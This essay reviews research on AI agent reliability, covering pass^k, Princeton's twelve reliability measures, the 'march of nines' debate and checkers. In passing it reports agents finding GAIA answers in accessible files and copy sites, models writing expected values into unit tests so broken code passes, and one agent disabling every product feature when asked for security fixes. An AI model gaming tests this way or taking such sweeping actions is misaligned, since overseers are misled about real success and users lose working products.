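*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, pass^k is *p*ᵏ, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts (0.9⁸). With eight attempts, pass^k is 80% for the steady agent above and 17% for the erratic one. The similarly named pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, is also 80% for the steady agent but almost 100% for the erratic one.

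τ-bench simulates customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow company rules and use tools to look up and change records. A run succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. In 2024, agents built on models like GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. On the retail tasks, their pass^8, the chance that all eight runs of the same task succeed, was below 25%.

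More recent models are still far from succeeding on every run. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports results for 18 models on routine tasks in business software. GPT-5.5 did best, with a pass^5 of 52%. Several other GPT and Claude models scored in the high 40s, but Sonnet 4.6 scored 36% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 33%. Toloka built the test and sells data to AI developers. The tasks differ from those in τ-bench, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't measure progress since 2024.

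A low pass^5 can also come from tasks that the model never solves. With a pass^5 of 52%, GPT-5.5 could have an average success rate anywhere from 52%, if it always solves some tasks and never solves the others, to 88%, if it has the same chance on every task. Only the amount by which its average exceeds 52% reflects inconsistency.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of this kind. The Princeton team tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

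Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, simulated faults such as failed tool calls, and changed details like date formats and the names of tool settings. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. The team used these results to calculate twelve scores between 0 and 1, grouped into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Measure | Score |
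|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Choice of actions | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and similar quantities are from run to run |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated faults divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
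| | Environment | The same ratio with changed formats and tools |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | The chance that the agent was more confident in a success than in a failure, where 0.5 is guessing |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result |
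| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, in tasks that had one |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

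### What improved in two years

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely visibly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in τ-bench because its tasks are more structured, whereas an agent searching the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. These are the averages over both benchmarks for an early model and a recent one.

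| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.77 | 0.98 |

Nearly all of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability. Consistency did not change, and robustness started so high that it could hardly improve. Because robustness makes up a third of the overall score, this limits the upward trend regardless of how the other components change.

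In the robustness tests, most models already coped well with faults and changed formats, though the tests covered only a limited range of changes. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where the prompt robustness score ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. A GAIA agent that reads a question slightly differently may start an entirely different search, while the rules and tools in τ-bench leave fewer ways to misread a request.

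Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the latest models. Many agents therefore estimate their overall success rate better than before but are no better at identifying which tasks they have failed. On τ-bench, discrimination improved, but from a low level. GPT-5.2 scored 0.567, not much better than guessing, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page.

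Safety, which the overall score leaves out, improved a great deal. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of the τ-bench tasks, according to the compliance score on Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. GPT-5.2 did so in 5%, a gain of 1.1 nines. However, GPT-5.2's violations were almost as severe on average as Claude 3 Haiku's. GPT-4o judged which actions counted as violations. The most common kind was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

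### When constant failure counts as consistent

The formula for outcome consistency gives an agent full marks on a task if it always succeeds, and also if it always fails.

| Chance of success on a task | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

When an agent's chance of success on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency score falls from 0.64 to zero. The score returns to 0.64 when the chance of success reaches 90%. As models improve, their success rates on many tasks pass through the middle of this range, so outcome consistency can fall for a while because agents are getting better.

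Agents with very different accuracy can be equally consistent on GAIA. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent, Claude 3 Haiku, solves 12.9% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.84. The three agents with the highest overall reliability solve 69% to 79% of tasks and also score 0.84. GPT-5.5 solves 62.8% but scores only 0.60.

A fairer comparison leaves out the tasks that an agent never solves and measures how likely the agent is to solve a task again after solving it once. With five runs per task, an agent with accuracy *a* and outcome consistency *C* has a chance of about *a* − 5(1 − *C*)/16 of succeeding on both of two runs. Dividing this by *a* gives the chance of repeating a success. The table averages the results for agents of similar accuracy on GAIA.

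| Accuracy | Agents | Average accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance of repeating a success | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 3 | 22% | 0.80 | 70% | 0.76 |
| 30% to 65% | 8 | 43% | 0.67 | 74% | 0.77 |
| Above 65% | 4 | 74% | 0.84 | 93% | 0.84 |

Agents in the middle group are twice as accurate as those in the least accurate group, but their overall reliability is barely different. Their outcome consistency is lower, but they are slightly more likely to repeat a success. Agents in the most accurate group have a 7% chance of failing a task they have already solved, compared with 30% in the least accurate group.

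That is a gain of 0.64 nines, compared with 0.48 for accuracy, so reliability has not lagged by this measure. In base-10 log-odds, however, accuracy gains 1.02 and the chance of repeating a success gains only 0.77. Which of the two seems to lag therefore depends on the unit, as it does when comparing reliability with reasoning.

This comparison is also limited because part of the rise in the chance of repeating a success comes from higher accuracy. An agent with the same chance of success on every task repeats its successes at exactly its average success rate. The comparison also uses small groups of agents, formed by accuracy rather than release date. GPT-5.5 repeats a success about 80% of the time on GAIA, less often than some less accurate agents, so high accuracy does not guarantee consistency.

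### The researchers' answer

Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks. They attribute this to low accuracy, since a model that fails a task on every run is still consistent. They want measures that do not rise automatically with accuracy, because they are interested in how agents fail as well as how often. An agent that always fails the same 40% of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails a different 40% each time.

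They also address the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect, and two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. That is a good reason to measure consistency separately, but a flat consistency score still isn't evidence that agents fail as often as before at tasks they have mastered.

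In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also give reasons they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. Progress in reliability may also be slower than progress in accuracy without being slow in absolute terms. If the trend at the time continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

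If each tenfold increase in compute counts as the same amount of difficulty, this expectation is the same as Douglas's claim that each increase adds the same number of nines. The post presents the expectation as a judgement, not a finding. It also argues that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before its remaining unpredictability stopped mattering, and expresses doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that.

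### Which measures avoid the problem

The scores for the choice and order of actions avoid this problem because they compare only successful runs, as Princeton's *Methodology* explains. Agents tend to choose similar actions each time but vary the order. On the tracker, scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the choice of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. But an agent that reaches the right answer by a different route each time scores lower. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such flexibility can be useful and suggest leaving these scores out when it is.

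Failed tasks also don't raise an agent's robustness score, which is the ratio of the tasks it solves under changed conditions to those it normally solves. For weak agents, though, the ratio is based on very few tasks. Claude 3 Haiku solves 20.5% of the 26 airline tasks, or about five.

Predictability penalises an agent that fails while claiming to have succeeded, which is why Claude 3 Haiku scores only 0.38 on τ-bench. But the score can also rise just because an agent succeeds more often. Suppose an agent always states 90% confidence. If it succeeds 20% of the time, its Brier score is 0.35 and its calibration score is 0.30. If its success rate rises to 80%, these scores rise to 0.83 and 0.90, although its confidence still doesn't indicate which tasks it got right. This effect may explain some of the improvement in predictability, and so in overall reliability.

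Discrimination depends much less on accuracy, because it only compares an agent's confidence in its successes with its confidence in its failures. On GAIA, it averages 0.74 in the least accurate and middle groups, and 0.68 in the most accurate group. This supports the view that one kind of reliability has not kept up with accuracy. The remaining failures may also be harder to recognise, since better agents no longer make the obvious mistakes.

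An outside review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, questions whether the twelve measures are independent. If some of them rise together, averaging them counts the same property twice. The review also criticises the equal weights and the reliance on agents' self-reported confidence.

### Other sources of inconsistency

Language models normally pick each token partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off for non-reasoning models, leaving only small differences between runs, such as those caused by hardware. They could not turn it off for reasoning models, so they used the developers' default settings. All the reasoning models in the study date from December 2024 or later, so random sampling may have reduced the consistency of the newer agents but not the older ones.

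*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) points out that in τ-bench, both the agent's replies and the simulated customer's messages can change between runs. An agent may fail on its second attempt because the customer explained the problem less clearly.

The first version of the study also had an error in its consistency formula, which four readers pointed out. A task scored zero unless all five of an agent's attempts had the same result, so four successes scored the same as two. Under the corrected formula, four successes score 0.36 and two score 0.04.

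The team also found that agents could look up the answers to GAIA tasks. The answers were in a file the agents could access, file paths included the benchmark's name, and some agents went directly to websites that had copies of the answers. After fixing these problems, correcting the formula and adding newer models, the Princeton team still found that accuracy was rising much faster than reliability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

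### How flat consistency fits with longer horizons

METR's 80% horizons have grown quickly over the same period. The two findings are compatible because outcome consistency, unlike a horizon, is an average over all the tasks in a set, including tasks the agent almost never completes.

The table shows how three hypothetical models perform on five groups of tasks. Tasks in each group are longer than those in the previous group by the same factor. Each new model does as well on a given group as its predecessor did on the next shorter one.

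| Task group | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Short | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Medium | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Long | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Longest | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Average success | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

With each model, the 50% and 80% horizons grow by the same factor, and reliability on the shortest tasks rises by exactly one nine. But outcome consistency hardly changes, because each model has a group of tasks that it solves about half the time, and only the length of those tasks increases. Consistency could therefore stay flat while reliability gains nines as steadily as Douglas described.

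The Princeton results do not show that this happened, because the team reports averages over tasks of all kinds. Testing Douglas's claim would mean following a fixed group of easy tasks from one model to the next and counting the failures. With five runs per task, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce about one failure across 165 tasks.

### Larger models and more reasoning

Rabanser and colleagues order models by release date and accuracy, not by training compute, so even if reliability has lagged, their study can't show how much a tenfold increase in compute improves reliability.

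They do compare smaller models with larger ones. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that a larger model knows more ways to approach a task and so varies more from run to run. Smaller models could also score well on consistency because they usually solve fewer tasks, and failing a task every time counts as consistent. Outcome consistency can get worse while a model makes fewer mistakes, as can the variance share in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

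This comparison is also much less controlled than one within an open family such as Qwen3. The study sorts models into efficient, frontier and reasoning types, and the developers do not publish the models' sizes. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than a month apart, but the study classes Pro as a reasoning model and Flash as an efficient one, so the types differ in more than size.

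Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, although their accuracy improved more than their reliability. They were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench or more predictable on GAIA. The study includes GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning, which is a cleaner comparison than any between models of different sizes, but the two versions differ mainly in inference compute.

### Mistakes on easy questions

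Another way to test reliability is to give models questions they should always get right. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They revised fifteen existing datasets to remove as many wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions as possible, and called the results platinum benchmarks. People tend to blame faulty questions for the last few per cent of failures on an ordinary benchmark, but most failures that remain after the revision must be the model's own.

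Even the best models of the time made simple mistakes on basic tasks, according to a summary in the survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). This supports Douglas's view that capable models lacked nines of reliability on tasks they could usually do. The summary does not show how fast reliability improves, and the models it covers are now well out of date.

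Faulty questions also affected the τ-bench results. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, accuracy and predictability improved for almost every agent, because some agents had been confident and right while the answer key was wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which fits how it is scored, since an agent that always fails a broken task already counts as fully consistent on it.

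## Whether reliability was what agents lacked

In March 2024 Douglas expected useful agents to arrive fairly suddenly. He told Dwarkesh Podcast that agents were held back because models solved each task in a chain only about 90% of the time, and that reaching 99% would largely fix the problem. A model that succeeds at each task 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing ten in a row, while one that succeeds 99% of the time has a 90% chance. Agents came into wide use over the next two years, so we can check whether a lack of reliability was what held them back.

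### Douglas's second thoughts

By May 2025 Douglas had joined Bricken at Anthropic and was working on RL. In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel asked whether missing nines of reliability still kept software agents from doing a full day's work. Douglas, who had earlier given that explanation, said it was "in retrospect, probably not what's limiting them". He now blamed a lack of context and difficulty with changes across many files and vague tasks that require exploration. He said models could solve very hard problems if someone had defined them narrowly. They did well with a good feedback loop, such as tests that show whether code works, and struggled without one.

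Bricken disagreed: "I still think that it's the nines of reliability." He argued that models could do much more than most users assumed if someone prompted them well or built the right program around them. An early internal demo had planned a camping trip for him, including navigating a government booking site. Patel had mentioned research from Tsinghua University in which a base model, given enough tries, answered questions as well as a version trained to reason. Bricken thought RL added nines of reliability by making the model choose sensible actions more often. Douglas thought the researchers had probably used too little RL compute to show what RL could add. Bricken made an exception for Claude's struggles with Pokémon at the time, which he attributed mostly to how it used its memory system.

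The two views overlap, because feedback is also how developers train a model to be reliable. Douglas said in the same interview that RL could deliver "expert human reliability and performance, given the right feedback loop". A lack of context is a different problem from unreliability. An agent that doesn't know a company's naming rules will break them on every attempt, while one that makes random mistakes will often succeed if it tries again.

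Repeated runs can help distinguish unreliability from a lack of ability or knowledge. On about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others, as an unreliable model would. It never solved another third. Some of those failures may also be slips, since a long enough chain of unreliable steps fails nearly every time, but others probably reflect something the model could not do or did not know.

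Douglas also predicted that within a year software agents would do close to a junior engineer's day of work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work. Whether he was right depends on how reliable the work has to be. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a METR horizon of 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%.

His later remarks mention both kinds of limit. In another interview from May 2025, according to a summary by TubeGraph, he said that agents' reliability should be judged by their success rate over different time horizons, and that they did better with several attempts than with one. He also rejected the idea that progress required many more orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. In February 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's Sholto Douglas on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), he described models as semi-reliable on tasks of six to eight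 hours. He no longer wrote any of his own code, but he had to switch between several copies of Claude and guide each one. He named orchestration, or coordinating many agents, as the bottleneck. This becomes a problem only once single agents work fairly well.

### The march of nines

Karpathy gave the best-known version of the case for nines when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. He had led self-driving at Tesla for five years, and called progress there a "march of nines" in which each nine takes the same amount of work. A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. Waymo gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014, but more than a decade later he still did not consider self-driving finished.

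If each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, the failure rate falls exponentially as work accumulates. Gaining one nine per tenfold increase in compute is different, because each nine then takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

| Reliability | Total work, if each nine takes the same | Total compute, at one nine per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 | 10 |
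| 99.9% | 3 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1,000 |

Over time, however, the two laws can look the same. If training compute grows between 2.3-fold and fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 to 33 months. Karpathy remembers Tesla adding a nine every 20 to 30 months. The match is probably a coincidence, but it shows why we can't use steady progress over time to tell which law holds. Karpathy's "work" also includes finding and fixing specific situations where a system fails, and a larger training run may not do that.

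Patel objected that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Karpathy was not sure how much of this the models have without further engineering, and thought they still had many gaps. But he accepted that software is far easier to change and deploy than anything physical.

### What changed in 2025

Several possible causes of better agents appeared at about the same time. RL on tasks with checkable answers had begun to work, at first with little compute. Patel recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put spending on it at around $1 million, compared with hundreds of millions for a base model. Tools also changed. Bricken and Douglas recalled that in early 2024 people used models in a chat window and copied code back and forth. A year later, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code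 could find the information they needed and save notes.

Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it observed the model staying focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours, but it gives no success rate. An interview with Douglas on The MAD Podcast, *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (2025), attributes such long sessions to self-correction and memory. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, found that the model more often wrote and ran short tests of its own work, which generally made long tasks more reliable. But the model also sometimes tried overly creative workarounds when debugging.

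Then many programmers noticed a sudden change. Karpathy had been sceptical of agents in October 2025, but The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that he saw them cross "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. Karpathy (2026) writes in *LLM Coding Notes* that he did about 80% of his coding by hand, with autocomplete, in November, and that agents did 80% by December. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". According to Daniliants, in *AI state of the union*, Willison dates the change to November, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 came out.

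In 2024, Douglas predicted a step like this, and it doesn't require a large jump in reliability. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's. If the success curve kept its usual shape, failures on short, familiar tasks fell by nearly half, a gain of less than 0.3 nines. A chain of such tasks that used to succeed 20% of the time would then succeed 43% of the time. Programmers could easily feel that agents had gone from not working to working.

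Karpathy, however, credited the models' quality, long-term coherence and tenacity. Tenacity is useful when something has gone wrong. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports one of his examples, in which an agent worked for 30 minutes on a video analysis dashboard, solved the problems it ran into and delivered a finished result without having to get every step right the first time.

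### What recovery is worth

An agent that repairs its mistakes doesn't need to be as reliable at each step. Suppose a task has 500 steps and the agent must finish it 80% of the time.

| Share of errors the agent repairs | Accuracy needed per step | Nines needed per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.955% | 3.35 |
| 90% | 99.55% | 2.35 |
| 99% | 95.5% | 1.35 |

Each nine of repair replaces one nine of accuracy. Something similar holds for whole tasks if a checker inspects each result and the agent starts again whenever the checker rejects one. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the checker accepts every good result but catches a share *c* of the bad ones, then

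final success rate = *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and retries whenever a checker catches a failure, a checker that catches 90% of failures raises its success rate to 98.9%. This cuts the failure rate almost tenfold, from 10% to 1.1%, and takes only 1.1 attempts on average. By the estimate from METR's horizons, getting the same improvement from training would take about a hundred times the compute.

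The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If an agent always fails a particular task, starting again doesn't help, although a good checker can at least warn the user. The agent's mistakes must also be reversible, which is true of a deleted line of code but not of an email sent to 10,000 customers.

Checkers can also miss errors, and one that catches only half of the bad results adds about 0.3 nines. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) lists faulty self-judgement among the ways long runs fail. An agent may consider an application finished when it has a convincing button that does nothing. Douglas described models that worked out what a unit test was checking and wrote in the expected values, so the test passed even though the code didn't work. If a model does that, the measured success rate will be higher than the real one.

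### Separating the model from its tools

The same talk cites METR's 50% horizons of about one hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Both used a minimal scaffold (the program that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools), so most of the gain must have come from the models. With a success curve of the usual shape, the gain equals about 0.9 nines on a familiar task. The models may have improved through size, data or RL, and they may also have learned to use their tools and check their work better, but the comparison can't separate these effects.

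Changing the software around a model can also help. Deleting older turns improved Gemma3 12B's performance on the running-sum test without any extra training compute, though that task was artificial.

Developers are training models and scaffolds together, which makes their effects harder to separate. Willison (2026) quotes Meta's announcement that it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2, added more varied training environments, and trained the model together with its coding agent, Muse Code. If such a model does better, some of the improvement is due to training compute, but nobody outside Meta can say how much.

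One team's experience, also reported by Willison (2026), suggests that the model matters even when the workflow stays the same. The team could let Claude Fable 5 and its successor work with great autonomy, but Claude Opus 5.5 was not quite good enough for that. When the team asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review, the model turned off every feature in the product and marked them all to be turned back on later. This is only an anecdote, but Astra seems to have carried out the wrong plan thoroughly rather than made a random slip, so more accurate steps would not have helped. The failure fits Douglas's 2025 diagnosis better than his 2024 one.

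### How often long tasks need help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the most direct figures on agents in real work, although they are about OpenAI's own researchers using its own agents. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 across several levels of difficulty. Even so, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the analysis left out sessions with unclear results.

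So agents completed fewer than half of these tasks without help, even if every attempt eventually succeeded. In METR's terms, their unaided 50% horizon on this work was shorter than about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a longer horizon on METR's tasks, but those tasks are cleaner and the model is from a different company. An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed. A researcher may step in to save time, to supply missing context or after a change of mind, and OpenAI's figures don't separate these cases from corrections of mistakes.

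People use agents heavily even though agents still need help. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices. At Anthropic, an agent called Claude Tag lands 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering changes, Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Both companies sell agents and reported these figures themselves. In an outside estimate by SemiAnalysis, which Douglas cited in his February interview, Claude Code's share of all commits (saved code changes) on GitHub doubled from 2% to 4% in six weeks. These figures show that agents are useful, but they don't show how often agents fail.

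Longer workflows still cause trouble in ordinary business use. In Asplund's interview *Ops lead at Scale AI on using Claude Cowork & Codex*, an operations lead at the data company said that reliability dropped sharply once a workflow connected more than four or five systems. Compounding errors could explain this.

Unreliability is also users' most common concern. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude interview 80,508 of its users about their hopes and fears for AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 26.7% raised unreliability, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. A broader count included anyone who discussed unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions. That share was 37%, and about four in five of them had experienced it themselves. The sample consisted of active users, and Claude also classified their answers.

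The category covers failed tasks, invented citations and the burden of checking answers, and most of the interviews were not specifically about agents. The survey is therefore better evidence that AI in general lacks reliability than that agents in particular do. People who use AI less may worry about other things. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans at about the same time, the most common fear was job loss, at 64%.

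### When a failed attempt is cheap

How many nines an agent needs depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a completed task is worth $100, and running the agent and checking its work costs $15. If a failed attempt does no other harm, the agent is worth using at any success rate above 15%. If each failure that gets past the checks causes $10,000 of damage, the success rate has to exceed 99.2%, or about two nines.

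Much of programming is of the first kind, which helps explain why agents spread there before they were very reliable. The programmer Dan Luu writes that agents do things that would get a person fired immediately, and that he responds by starting many more of them. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, he describes asking an agent to find which change between two dates had introduced a bug. The agent named a change from after the second date, which was a bad mistake, but he could spot it at once and ask again.

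Karpathy made a similar distinction in October 2025. He said the march of nines didn't apply to vibe coding, in which people let a model write software without worrying much about the code. It did apply to production code, where a single mistake could expose the personal data of millions of people. An Anthropic employee quoted by Willison (2026) in September argued that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by a person.

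In Anthropic's interviews, people in law, finance, government and healthcare mentioned unreliability at nearly twice the average rate. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into it themselves, yet lawyers were the group most likely to say that AI had already helped them make better decisions. A lawyer can benefit from an unreliable assistant if checking its answers takes less time than finding them would.

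Heavier use also means people need more nines of reliability. Patel pointed out that a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, and that a coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make one much sooner because it writes code constantly. If a company gives agents three times as much work and their failure rate stays the same, it will have three times as many failures to catch.
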